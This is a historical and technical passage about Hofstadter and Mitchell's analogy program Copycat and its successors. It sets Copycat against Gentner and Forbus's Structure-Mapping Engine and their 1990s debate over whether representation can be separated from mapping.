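The memo of January 1984 was mostly a plan, and Hofstadter needed someone to help him build the program. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021) describes how Melanie Mitchell, who had taken only a handful of computer science courses, applied to graduate school at the last minute and joined his new laboratory at the University of Michigan. The two worked on Copycat for the next six years. Mitchell wrote her doctoral thesis about it and then a book, *Analogy-Making as Perception* (1993). She and Hofstadter also wrote a long chapter about it for *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), in which he and his students, as the Fluid Analogies Research Group, collected accounts of their programs.

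Copycat had two predecessors. Hofstadter's Jumbo (1983) rearranged jumbled letters into English-like words. It had no dictionary, only some knowledge of which letters tend to go together, and it kept building clusters such as "sh" and taking them apart again. His student Marsha Meredith wrote Seek-Whence (1986), which tried to predict the next term of sequences like this one:

```
2 1 2 2 2 2 2 3 2 2 4 2 ...
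```

After five terms, the program might read this as 2's alternating with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and predict a 3. The next term is a 2, so it has to regroup the terms it has already seen. The grouping that works is (2 1 2) (2 2 2) (2 3 2), with each whole number between two 2's. In *Metacat*, a thesis written under Hofstadter, Marshall (1999) says both programs could revise their descriptions as new evidence came in. Neither had a model of concepts, and Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote Copycat to supply one.

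### Why letter strings

Copycat is shown a change to one string of letters and has to do "the same thing" to another. If abc changes to abd, almost everyone changes ijk to ijl. Someone could also answer ijd, because the c became a d, or leave ijk alone, because it contains no c. But Hofstadter and Mitchell note that even the people who suggest these answers find them unconvincing.

Their next puzzle is harder. If aabc changes to aabd, what does ijkk change to? People give several answers, and each comes from a different version of the rule. (A letter's successor is the next letter of the alphabet, and its predecessor is the one before.)

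```
ijkl    replace the rightmost letter by its successor
ijll    replace the rightmost group by its successor
hjkk    replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor
```

The answer ijkl follows the rule literally and splits up the two k's. A person gets ijll by letting "letter" slip to "group". The answer hjkk comes from noticing that aabc has a double letter at its left end and ijkk has one at its right end. Matching aa with kk in effect means reading ijkk backwards, which makes i the counterpart of c. The letters also run down the alphabet in that direction, so "successor" slips to "predecessor" and i becomes h.

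The same two slippages would turn ijk into hjk, a silly answer, because nothing in that puzzle gives a reason to read it backwards. Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a reason a pressure, and compare it to the strain that must build up in rock before it slips in an earthquake. They wanted Copycat to make the slippages in the second puzzle but not in the first.

Letters have an advantage over Watergate for studying analogy, because an experimenter can double one k and see what changes. The group compared the method with physics, where researchers worked out the laws of motion by ignoring friction. In this microdomain, "successor" stands for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a run like abc stands for a family or a workplace. Hofstadter and Mitchell left out everything that matters only for letters, including their sounds, their shapes and the words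 they spell. They also left out arithmetic, so Copycat cannot use the fact that t comes eleven places after i. In Copycat's alphabet, a does not follow z.

Ken Forbus and colleagues, who worked on a rival model, objected in 1998 that analogy matters most when it carries ideas from one domain to another, and that a program confined to letters could not show this. Marshall replied that a domain is only a set of concepts, and that two letter strings can call for different sets. In one of Copycat's puzzles, abc is ordered by its letters and mrrjjj by the sizes of its groups. He asked whether an analogy between the solar system and an atom joins two domains, astronomy and atomic physics, or stays inside one, scientific models.

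Marshall's reply deals with the objection about domains, but a practical difference between Copycat and people remains. A person who compares Iran-Contra with Watergate first has to pick Watergate out of everything they remember. Copycat is given both situations and has only about sixty concepts to apply to them. Marshall acknowledges that the group had left retrieval from a large memory and the learning of new concepts for later.

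### The Slipnet

Copycat has three main parts. The Slipnet contains its permanent concepts, the Workspace contains whatever it has worked out so far about the current puzzle, and the Coderack contains small pieces of code waiting to run.

The Slipnet is a network in which each node is the core of a concept, such as *a*, *successor*, *leftmost*, *group* or *opposite*. Every node has an activation between 0 and 100, which represents how relevant the concept currently seems. When Copycat finds an instance of a concept in the puzzle, the node's activation rises and some of it spreads to neighbouring nodes. The node's activation then decays unless Copycat finds more instances. If the activation passes a threshold, it may also jump at random to 100.

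Each node also has a fixed conceptual depth, which Hofstadter and Mitchell assigned by hand. Depth is roughly how far a concept is from what anyone can see directly. Seeing an *a* takes no effort, seeing that *b* follows *a* takes a little work, and seeing that two strings run in opposite directions takes some insight, so *opposite* is deeper than *successor*, which is deeper than *a*. Deep concepts are hard to activate, but they stay active longer and resist slipping. Hofstadter and Mitchell's motto was "deep stuff doesn't slip in good analogies".

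Links join related concepts, and a short link makes slippage easier. Many links have a label that is itself a node. *Opposite* labels the links between *left* and *right*, between *first* and *last*, and between *successor* and *predecessor*. When *opposite* becomes active, all of these links shrink together, so one reversal makes others more likely. The program's code expresses these ideas in a few simple formulas:

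```
activation lost per update = activation × (100 − depth) / 100
closeness                  = 100 − length of link
ease of slippage           = closeness × (1 − (depth / 100)²)
```

The letter *a* has a depth of 10 and loses 90 per cent of its activation at each update, while *opposite*, with a depth of 90, loses 10 per cent. A link labelled *opposite* normally has a length of 80, and it shrinks to 32 when *opposite* is fully active. *Successor* and *predecessor* both have a depth of 50. The ease of slipping from one to the other is therefore 20 × 0.75 = 15 in an ordinary puzzle, and 68 × 0.75 = 51 once *opposite* has become fully active. (When two concepts differ in depth, the formula uses the average.)

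Hofstadter and Mitchell think of a concept as a core surrounded by a blurred halo of other concepts it might slip to. The halo changes with the context and returns to its normal shape afterwards. They argued that slippage needs an explicit core, because a jump from one concept to another has to start and end somewhere. Connectionist networks that spread a concept over many units, they argued, could have no counterpart to slippage. That claim became harder to defend when language models, which have no labelled cores, began to solve letter-string puzzles.

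Hofstadter and Mitchell chose the conceptual depths in Copycat's Slipnet based on which concepts kept appearing in the answers they admired. This is reasonable for a model of an adult mind, since adults also approach a puzzle with a sense of what tends to matter. But it means that Copycat's preference for good answers came partly from its designers, and critics later charged that they had tailored the Slipnet to the answers they wanted.

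### The Workspace and the Coderack

At the start of a run, the Workspace contains three strings. The only information about them is each letter's category, which letters are next to each other, and which are leftmost and rightmost. Copycat starts with much less information than the Watergate program did, because its input doesn't identify abc as a sequence or kk as a pair.

Copycat builds several kinds of structure on the letters. A bond joins neighbours in a string, such as two identical letters or i and its successor j. A run of matching bonds can become a group, which can be part of a larger group. A bridge joins items that play the same role in different strings, and it records any slippage this requires. In the ijkk puzzle, a bridge can join aa to kk because both are pairs of identical letters, with a slippage from *leftmost* to *rightmost*. Copycat also builds a rule that describes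 how the first string changed, and later uses the slippages to translate that rule for the other string.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building. Some only test an idea, such as whether two letters would make a good bond, and others add or destroy a structure. At first the Coderack contains only codelets that look for anything of interest. As concepts become active, they add codelets that search for more examples of those concepts, so finding one successor bond makes Copycat more likely to find others. No part of the program supervises the rest. Hofstadter and Mitchell compared codelets to ants, like those in Aunt Hillary, and to enzymes in a cell. A more practical source was Hearsay II, a 1970s speech-recognition program that used clues from sounds and meanings at the same time.

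Copycat picks the next codelet at random, with more urgent codelets more likely to run. This gives each way of seeing the puzzle a share of the program's time in proportion to the total urgency of the codelets that favour it. Suppose the Coderack holds a hundred codelets of urgency 1 that favour one view, and a single codelet of urgency 10 that favours another. The hundred make up 91 per cent of the total urgency, so one of them will probably run next. If Copycat always ran the most urgent codelet first, the hundred would have to wait, and they would never run if new codelets of higher urgency kept arriving.

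### Temperature and the parallel terraced scan

The amount of randomness depends on a number called the temperature, which runs from 0 to 100. It is high when Copycat has found little order in the strings and falls as good structures accumulate. The code calculates it from the "unhappiness" of the letters and groups, which is high for an item that few structures connect to the others, and from the strength of the rule:

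```
temperature = 0.8 × average unhappiness + 0.2 × (100 − strength of rule)
```

The average gives more weight to important items, and the rule's strength counts as zero until there is a rule. Temperature then affects nearly every choice the program makes. When a codelet has to choose among several items, the code raises each item's score to a power before turning the scores into probabilities:

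```
weight = score ^ ((100 − temperature) / 30 + 0.5)
```

If one letter has twice the score of another, Copycat is only 1.4 times as likely to choose it at a temperature of 100, where the power is 0.5. It is exactly twice as likely to do so at 85, nearly six times at 40, and about fourteen times at 0. Copycat therefore chooses almost at random when it has found little structure in the puzzle, and favors higher-scoring options more strongly as its interpretation improves.

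The group called the resulting search a parallel terraced scan. Copycat explores many possibilities at once, in stages that each take more computation than the last. In mrrjjj, one codelet might find that the two r's match, another might estimate how well a bond between them would fit with existing structures, and a third might build it. Copycat considers making the pair a group only after these steps. Most ideas fail at an early stage, so the program can test unlikely ones without wasting much time. Copycat ran on an ordinary computer that executed one codelet at a time, but it mixed steps from different tasks so that all of them advanced, at different speeds.

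In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989), Mitchell and Hofstadter supported this strategy with a problem from probability theory. A gambler has a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. John Holland, a computer scientist at Michigan, had argued that the gambler should give the arm that looks better an exponentially growing share of the plays, without abandoning the other. The comparison makes the strategy plausible but does not prove that Copycat's version is the best. A slot machine's arms have fixed rates and pay real money, whereas a codelet has only an estimate of how promising a structure is, and that estimate depends on what other codelets have built.

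### A run on xyz

The puzzle that best shows these parts working together is "abc changes to abd; what does xyz change to?" Many people answer xya, but Copycat's designers ruled this out by giving z no successor, because they wanted a puzzle in which the obvious approach would fail. Mitchell and Hofstadter describe one full run of the program on this puzzle.

Copycat starts at a temperature of 100. Early codelets build bonds between neighbouring letters and a bridge from c to z, since both are rightmost, and the temperature falls to 76. The change from c to d has activated *successor*, so codelets search for more successor bonds and find them in xyz. Copycat had also been considering a bond in the other direction, with y as the predecessor of z, but does not keep it. It then groups each string as a sequence that rises through the alphabet from left to right, and matches a with x, b with y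 and c with z. No concept has had to slip, and the temperature is almost zero. The rule is to replace the rightmost letter by its successor, so the program tries to find the successor of z and fails.

This failure, called a snag, raises the temperature back to 100. Structures that had been nearly impossible to dislodge now break easily, and the bridge from a to x is one of the first to break. Because z caused the snag, the node for *z* becomes highly active, and activation spreads from it to *alphabetic-last* and then to *alphabetic-first*. Copycat had not used either concept until then. It can now use them to build a bridge from a, the first letter of the alphabet and the leftmost in its string, to z, the last letter of the alphabet and the rightmost in its string.

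With that bridge in place, it makes sense to read xyz from right to left, as a group that runs down the alphabet from z. The temperature drops to 60 while codelets are still rebuilding the string this way, and it keeps falling as the rest of the mapping changes to fit:

```
first reading     a–x  b–y  c–z    replace rightmost letter by its successor
second reading    a–z  b–y  c–x    replace leftmost letter by its predecessor
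```

"Rightmost" has slipped to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", so x becomes w and the answer is wyz.

The run is a good example of what Hofstadter had asked for in his sketch of a program for Bongard problems, which would revise its descriptions when they failed. Copycat's designers had not written a rule for reversing the string, but they had decided what should happen after a snag, including the jump in temperature and the extra activation for the letter responsible. These measures were general, but they strongly pushed the program in a useful direction.

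The run was also unusual, since Copycat seldom found wyz in 1989. More often it answered xyd, by describing the original change as "replace the rightmost letter by d", or xyz, by changing only c's, or yyz, by replacing the leftmost letter with its successor. The yyz answer contains half of the insight, because it changes "rightmost" to "leftmost" but keeps "successor". On most runs Copycat either never built the bridge from a to z or soon destroyed it.

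### An easier puzzle and a harder one

*Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) had used the same change from abc to abd with different target strings, each of which needs its own translation of the rule. Copycat starts on ijk as it does on xyz, but k has a successor, so the rule works as it stands, the temperature stays low and the program answers ijl. The concept *opposite* never becomes active enough to make a reversal likely.

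Copycat hits no snag with the target mrrjjj. It can change the j's to k's and answer mrrkkk, as most people do. The puzzle is hard because this answer leaves out the most noticeable thing about abc, that it forms a sequence. The letters m, r and j do not form a sequence, but their groups contain one, two and three letters, and anyone who sees this can lengthen the last group to four and answer mrrjjjj.

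*The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) traces a run that reached this answer. Copycat groups the r's and the j's quickly, since it finds identical letters more easily than any other pattern. It also happens to record that the group rr has a length of 2. This is of no use at first, and the concept *length* begins to lose activation. At around the 225th codelet, a weaker rule, "replace the rightmost letter by d", displaces the better one for a while. If the run had ended then, the answer would have been mrrddd.

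The single m remains unconnected to the rest of the string, which keeps the temperature fairly high. Because the m is beside two groups of identical letters, Copycat tries treating it as a one-letter group of the same kind, although the program is normally strongly biased against such groups. The new group's unusual size makes the program more likely to consider *length*, and codelets detect that 2 follows 1. The temperature falls to 36. Copycat then assigns jjj a length of 3 and can treat the whole string as a sequence and match it with abc. "Letter" slips to "group" and "letter of the alphabet" slips to "length", so the rule becomes "replace the length of the rightmost group by its successor".

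In about 650 runs on this puzzle, the program gave nine different answers. The table lists them from most to least frequent, with the average final temperature of the runs that produced each one.

| Answer | How Copycat arrives at it | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | Rightmost group changes to its successor | 42 |
| mrrjjk | Rightmost letter changes to its successor | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | Length of rightmost group changes to its successor | 14 |
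| mrrjkk | Last two j's count as a group | 49 |
| nrrjjj | The m plays the role of the c | 40 |
| mrrjjd | Rightmost letter changes to d | 56 |
| mrrjjj | Only c's change | 65 |
| mrrddd | Rightmost group changes to d's | 54 |
| drrjjj | The m plays the role of the c and changes to d | 56 |

A low final temperature means that Copycat has found a lot of consistent structure behind its answer. Hofstadter and Mitchell realized only after building the program that they could use this number as Copycat's own rating of the answer's quality. mrrjjjj has by far the best score, although Copycat found it much less easily than mrrkkk. That seems right, since the answer that comes to mind first is often not the one people like best when they see the alternatives. But the measure is crude, since Copycat rated nrrjjj, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call downright bizarre, slightly better than mrrkkk.

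### How well it matched people

Mitchell surveyed people on these puzzles and compared their answers with the program's. According to Marshall's summary of her results, people and Copycat gave a similar range of answers on many puzzles, and Copycat's most frequent answers tended to be the ones people suggested most often. Copycat's final temperatures also often agreed with people's judgements of the answers' quality.

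Copycat also gave answers that people almost never would, which Mitchell sorted into three kinds: it built a group for no good reason, such as rss at the end of ppqqrrss, made a slippage without any pressure to do so, or used the lengths of groups when they were irrelevant to the puzzle. All of these were rare. Marshall considers them a strength, because a program that could never produce strange answers could never find mrrjjjj either. This is a fair defence of the search method but less convincing as a claim about human psychology, since people can usually tell when their ideas are strange, and Copycat could not.

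The comparison is weak evidence for the theory in any case. Mitchell and Hofstadter wrote that they did not mean Copycat's frequencies to match people's closely, because they were modelling flexibility in general and not the particular ways people deal with letters. For example, they left out people's habit of reading from left to right and their greater familiarity with the start of the alphabet. These omissions are sensible in an idealized model, but they make it hard to say which results would have counted against the model. Copycat does show that a program with no central reasoner can build its own descriptions, abandon them when they fail, and usually reach an answer that people find reasonable.

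### Tabletop and Letter Spirit

Robert French tested whether the design was as general as Hofstadter claimed by applying it to something other than letters. In his program, Tabletop, two people named Henry and Eliza sit across a table from each other. Henry touches an object and says "Do this!", and the program has to choose what Eliza should touch. She could always reach across and touch the same object, but if Henry touches his cup and Eliza has one too, most people would expect her to touch her own.

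In *Probing the Emergent Behavior of Tabletop*, Hofstadter and French (1992) changed the objects on the table a few at a time and ran the program repeatedly on each arrangement. In the simplest one, Henry touches his cup, and Eliza has a cup in the diagonally opposite corner and a glass in the corner facing his. Tabletop chose the glass in only 5 per cent of runs. When they put two spoons beside Henry's cup and two beside Eliza's glass, it chose the glass in 45 per cent of runs, because the two clusters now corresponded. With larger matching sets of cutlery, it chose Eliza's cup in only 14 per cent of runs. Replacing the glass with a plate, which has less in common with a cup, raised that figure to 90 per cent.

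These results show the effect of pressure more clearly than any single run of Copycat, since the objects Eliza could touch often stayed the same while their surroundings changed. Tabletop again agreed only partly with people. In another arrangement, Eliza has only a glass, and Henry has a glass as well as the cup he touches. About 40 per cent of the people French tested matched the two glasses with each other, which leaves only Henry's cup for Eliza to touch. Tabletop made the same match in 12 per cent of runs.

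Letter Spirit, the group's alphabet-designing project, was more ambitious because it had to judge its own work. Given a few letters in an unusual style, it was meant to design the rest to match. The letters consist of straight segments on a small grid with 56 possible positions, so a style cannot depend on details such as line thickness. Marshall describes the intended method as a loop in which the program draws a letter, checks whether it is recognizable and in the right style, and revises it if necessary. Copycat had no such loop and stopped when it had an answer. Gary McGraw's 1995 thesis on Letter Spirit dealt mainly with recognizing letters, and John Rehling was still working on the design stage when Marshall wrote in 1999.

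### What Copycat could not do, and Metacat

Hofstadter and Mitchell acknowledged several of Copycat's limits. The Slipnet changes during a run but resets before the next one, so the program never learns a new concept and cannot benefit from having seen a puzzle before. Copycat can describe only changes that replace exactly one letter of the original string, so it could not write a rule for abc becoming cba.

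Marshall, who took over the program as a doctoral student, thought its most serious weakness was its lack of insight into its own answers. It could report a final temperature of 14 for mrrjjjj and 42 for mrrkkk, but it could not explain why one was better. It also kept no record of what it had tried, so after hitting the snag at z, it could rebuild the reading that had just failed and get stuck again. In terms of the MU puzzle, Copycat was more like the program that produces strings forever than the player who steps back and looks for a pattern.

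Marshall's Metacat (1999) records the important events in a run and describes the ideas behind each reading of a puzzle, for example that two strings run in the same direction or in opposite ones. If the record shows the same snag recurring, the program discourages the ideas that led to it, which makes other readings more likely. Marshall named the codelets that do this "jootsers", from Hofstadter's phrase "jumping out of the system". Metacat also stores its answers in a memory that lasts from one puzzle to the next. A new answer can trigger the recall of an earlier one, and the program can compare the two in simple English sentences. It can also work backwards from an answer that someone else proposes to find a justification for it.

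Metacat could describe many more kinds of change than Copycat, but some of its rules were too convoluted for a person to have thought of. Its explanations could also miss the point of an answer, and Marshall's examples include a misleading justification of hjkk. Marshall had chosen the terms Metacat used to monitor its own activity, just as Hofstadter and Mitchell had chosen the terms Copycat used to describe letters.

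## The dispute over representation and structure mapping, 1989–1998

While Hofstadter and Mitchell were working on Copycat, the leading theory of analogy came from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In 1983 she proposed that people understand an analogy by lining up the relations in one situation with the relations in another, a process she called structure mapping. She and the computer scientists Brian Falkenhainer and Ken Forbus turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), and published a full account in 1989. SME compares two descriptions it is given, whereas Copycat builds its own as it runs. Hofstadter thought that building the descriptions was the most important part of analogy-making, and that SME's designers had left it out.

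### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Gentner and Forbus (2025), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, illustrate the theory with two events, Fido chasing Fluffy and Fluffy chasing Squeaky. Anyone who sees the events as analogous matches chaser with chaser, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy and Fluffy to Squeaky, even though the easiest match is between Fluffy and Fluffy, the same animal. Two rules produce this result. Under *parallel connectivity*, if two statements correspond, whatever fills the same role in each must correspond too. Under the *one-to-one* rule, each item has only one counterpart, so the Fluffy of the second event cannot correspond to both Fido and the Fluffy of the first.

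Their longer example compares a flow of water with a flow of heat. Water runs through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and heat runs along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. In simplified form, SME might receive these statements:

```
WATER
1  greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial))
2  flow(water, beaker, vial, pipe)
3  cause(1, 2)
4  greater(diameter(beaker), diameter(vial))
5  liquid(water)

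HEAT
A  greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice))
B  flow(heat, coffee, ice, bar)
C  liquid(coffee)
```

SME first pairs up all the statements that use the same term, such as "greater" or "flow", and then pairs the items inside them. Each pairing is a *match hypothesis*, and at this stage the hypotheses can contradict one another:

```
1–A   pressure = temperature   beaker = coffee   vial = ice
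4–A   diameter = temperature   beaker = coffee   vial = ice
2–B   water = heat   beaker = coffee   vial = ice   pipe = bar
5–C   water = coffee
```

In the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), relations such as "greater" match only if they are identical. SME can pair different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, if that allows a larger structure to match.

SME then looks for consistent sets of hypotheses. Hypothesis 5–C makes coffee the counterpart of water, while the other three make it the counterpart of the beaker, so 5–C cannot join them. Statement A can match 1 or 4 but not both. SME chooses between them by *systematicity*, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Statement 3 ties the difference in pressure to the flow of water, but nothing ties the difference in diameter to anything else, so SME matches A to the difference in pressure.

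Statement 3 still has no counterpart in the description of heat, but both of the statements it connects do. SME therefore copies it across and proposes cause(A, B), meaning that the temperature difference makes the heat flow. Gentner and Forbus call this a *candidate inference*, because even a good analogy can suggest something false.

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a symbolic program, so it would work just as well if "heat" and "water" were replaced with meaningless codes. Its designers did not consider this a defect, because they theorized that people match structures the same way whatever the subject.

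### The argument of 1992

Chalmers and colleagues objected to where SME starts. They begin their case with the flexibility of perception, using DNA as one example. Someone who hears DNA compared to a zipper thinks of two strands coming apart, while someone who hears it compared to the source code of a computer program thinks of instructions that a cell translates into proteins. They accept that a person probably has a single rich representation of DNA in long-term memory, but argue that each comparison brings out a different part of it.

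Nobody can tell which facts belong in a short description of DNA without some idea of what it will be compared with. Chalmers and his co-authors therefore rejected the defence that a separate "representation module" will one day supply the descriptions. Such a module would have to pass on either everything about DNA, which leaves the mapping process to find what matters, or a short description suited to the analogy. As Morrison and Dietrich (1995) summarize the second difficulty in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, only someone who already knows, at least roughly, which analogy is coming can have the right description in advance. Chalmers and his co-authors held that building a description and mapping it are inseparable "even in principle", and that a program with ready-made descriptions leaves the hard part to its programmers.

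Their first target was BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues that searched for laws in tables of numbers. One of its successes was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). BACON used simple rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, it tries dividing one by the other, and if one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. With modern figures for three planets, measured against the Earth's distance and year, the search goes like this:

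```
           D       P        D/P     D²/P    D³/P²
Mercury    0.387   0.241    1.61    0.62    1.00
Earth      1.00    1.00     1.00    1.00    1.00
Jupiter    5.20    11.86    0.44    2.28    1.00
```

A planet's distance D and period P rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period.

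Kepler's first theory of the planets' distances, published in 1596, was based on nesting the five regular solids inside one another. He found his third law only in 1618. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter point out that he had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. They charge BACON's designers with "20-20 hindsight" for giving the program only the two columns of numbers that turned out to matter.

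Morrison and Dietrich agree, but they exaggerate when they add that any beginning physics student should be able to derive the law from data this tidy. In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave fourteen people the same two columns without saying what they represented, and only four found the law. BACON's search is therefore a real part of scientific work, but the participants, like BACON, started with columns someone else had chosen. A Dutch study, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, distinguishes the aim of explaining how natural philosophers arrived at their laws from that of making new discoveries. BACON has both aims, and the charge of hindsight matters more for the first. Tidy data undermines its explanation of how Kepler found his law, but a scientist who wants a new law can use a program that needs tidy data.

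The second target was SME, which had mapped the solar system onto the atom, matching the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. Chalmers and his co-authors argued that whoever writes a description for SME has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that the program's performance is very sensitive to them. In the heat example, someone decided to treat heat as a substance that flows, as water does. If they had written `warms(coffee, ice)`, SME would have had no second flow to match. The three suspected that whoever wrote the descriptions in SME's published examples did so, at least to some extent, with the intended analogies in mind.

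Hofstadter's group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, avoided the usual term "analogical reasoning" because of its unwanted associations, and preferred to describe analogy as a kind of seeing.

### PHINEAS and the reply of 1998

Six years later, the structure-mapping researchers Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied at length in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They began by correcting a statement by Chalmers and his co-authors that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between the atom and the solar system. SME's designers had never said so. To discover the analogy, a person must first think of the solar system, and they had presented SME only as a model of the mapping that comes afterwards.

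Forbus and his co-authors accepted that building a description and mapping it affect each other, but denied that this makes the two inseparable. They noted that the lungs and the heart depend on each other completely, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying respiration and circulation separately. A program could likewise map a little, use the result to improve its descriptions, and then map again. They added that Mitchell's own book on Copycat cleanly separates the parts that build structures within a string from the parts that compare strings.

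Their main example was PHINEAS, a program that Falkenhainer had written in the 1980s to learn physical theories by analogy. In one test, it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put into cold water. PHINEAS had a theory of liquid flow but none of heat, so it could not explain the changes. It therefore searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal. SME compared the two cases and matched temperature with pressure. PHINEAS then used the match to propose a new process, PROCESS-1, that equalises temperatures as liquid flow equalises pressures.

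The new theory was incomplete because liquid needs a path to flow along, and the description of the brick did not include one. PHINEAS had background knowledge that a path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it, so contact could serve as the path. Finally, the program ran a simulation to check whether the new theory would produce the temperature changes it was meant to explain. Falkenhainer (1990) called this process the "map and analyze cycle", in which the program makes an initial match and then seeks more information about the parts that remain unmatched.

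PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim of inseparability. It consisted of separate modules, some of which its designers also used in other projects, and the comparison with liquid changed its description of the brick. Hofstadter's group could have taken PHINEAS into account. When the 1992 paper reappeared in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, it carried a note that Forbus had begun work on building representations since the article was written. Forbus and his co-authors replied that the 1989 paper on SME, which Chalmers and his co-authors had cited, already discussed PHINEAS.

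But PHINEAS started from a description of changing temperatures, written in a vocabulary that people had designed for this kind of physics problem. Someone watching the experiment might also have noticed the brick's colour, the hiss of steam or the rising water level. The description left these out, so the charge that programmers had selected the relevant details still applies to PHINEAS, though with less force than to BACON.

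The reply also describes an experiment that Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Gentner published in 1993. They used drawings of three creatures with hand-like shapes. The first clearly had three prongs, the second had three and a smaller bump that could count as a fourth, and the third clearly had four. People who listed what the first and second creatures had in common said that both had three prongs, while people who compared the second with the third said that both had four.

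This result is consistent with Hofstadter's position, because people described the same drawing differently depending on what they compared it to. Forbus and his co-authors thought their own approach could also explain it. A viewer might at first see only a row of bumps. An initial match with the three-pronged creature would then suggest that the ambiguous one also has three prongs, and the viewer would look again and group the three larger bumps. They admitted that this was a conjecture, although Ferguson had simulated something similar for symmetry in drawings. They also noted that flexibility has limits, since no comparison could make anyone see six prongs on the first creature.

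### Whose program was more flexible?

Hofstadter's group had contrasted Copycat, in which "successor" can slip to "predecessor", with SME, in which relations normally have to be identical. Forbus and his co-authors replied that this flexibility came from Copycat's designers, who had set the Slipnet's links and depths to produce appealing answers. They called this "hand-tailoring of inputs to achieve particular results", which Hofstadter's group had accused others of doing. The criticism is fair for the Slipnet, but not for the descriptions that Copycat builds for each puzzle.

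They also argued that SME could match things its designers had never thought of together. It cannot match `louder(Fred, Gina)` with `bigger(Bruno, Peewee)`, because the relations differ. If someone writes the same facts as comparisons of quantities, it can:

```
greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina))
greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee))
```

Loudness now corresponds to size, and the analogy extends to remedies, so a megaphone for Gina corresponds to stilts for Peewee. Copycat could do this only if a programmer had already added a link between loudness and size.

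They posed a puzzle that mixes letters and planets. If abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? They argued that SME could choose Mars if it had descriptions of the letters' order in the alphabet and the planets' distances from the sun. Copycat, they said, could not, however much it knew about letters and planets separately, because it would also need a ready-made link between the two orderings.

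They were right about Copycat, but the puzzle also illustrates the other side's complaint. Mars and Jupiter are both farther from the sun than Venus, so SME would need a description that records which planet comes next as well as which is farther out. If the description gave the planets' sizes instead, Jupiter would be the better answer, because Mars is smaller than Venus. Someone has to decide that distance is relevant and size is not, probably by looking at the letters.

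Forbus and his co-authors knew that SME's flexibility depended on how people wrote its input. They proposed that minds solve the problem by *re-representation*, rewriting two descriptions until they share a relation. Laura Kotovsky and Gentner had found some evidence for this in children. They asked four-year-olds whether a black-grey-black pattern went better with big-little-big or with big-big-little. The children did no better than chance at first, but improved after intensive practice with patterns of one kind, or after learning a word for what the patterns shared, such as "symmetry". They seem to have acquired a more general way to describe the patterns, which made the match possible. Adding more such techniques to SME was still a research goal in 1998.

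### Memory, learning and size

Forbus and his co-authors thought Copycat's most serious omissions were learning and retrieval from memory, both of which Hofstadter's group had left for later. Experiments had suggested that remembering a case and mapping it onto another follow different principles. When people are given two cases, they judge the analogy mostly by the relations they share, but which cases people remember depends more on superficial resemblance. On this account, the first reports of arms sales to Iran would more easily have reminded Americans of the 1979 hostage crisis, which also involved Iran, than of the Watergate burglary.

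Forbus and Gentner had built a model of retrieval from memory called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". It makes a quick, crude search of memory and then runs SME on the few cases it finds. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that other researchers later disputed the early claims that surface similarity drives retrieval. The argument for a separate retrieval module does not depend on those claims, since a theory of analogy has to explain why one case comes to mind rather than another.

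Hofstadter's group had also claimed that SME and similar programs worked only on very small descriptions and would need a radical redesign to handle large ones. Forbus and his co-authors replied that PHINEAS had a vocabulary of 174 predicates (terms for properties and relations), while Copycat had 26. In a sample problem for each program, PHINEAS used 88 relations to describe 11 entities, and Copycat used 15 to describe 9. Their counts excluded PHINEAS's stored examples and a general reasoning program it relied on, both of which would have increased the difference.

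These figures refute the claim about size. They do not support the authors' further conclusion that PHINEAS was better at building representations, because the totals do not separate the relations that PHINEAS worked out from those that people gave it. Of Copycat's 15 relations, nine only record a letter's position in its string (left, middle or right). Copycat had to find the other six, which are successors and groups.

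### *Mental Leaps* and gist extraction

Hofstadter made his most detailed attack on the mapping approach in a 1995 review of *Mental Leaps*, a book on analogy by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard. Their program, ACME, was a rival to SME. It joined all the possible correspondences in a network, let compatible ones strengthen each other and incompatible ones compete, and waited for the network to settle. One of its examples compared the events before the 1991 Gulf War with those before the Second World War:

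```
president-of(Saddam, Iraq)     führer-of(Hitler, Germany)
invade(Iraq, Kuwait)           occupy(Germany, Austria)
```

A reader sees Saddam and Hitler as dictators who attacked their neighbours, but Hofstadter showed that ACME could match them without using that information. Iraq is the only name that appears twice in the facts about Saddam, and Germany is the only one that appears twice in the facts about Hitler, so the other names can be matched by position. The facts that 5 is greater than 2 and that 2 is twice 1 have the same pattern, so Saddam could equally well correspond to the number 5.

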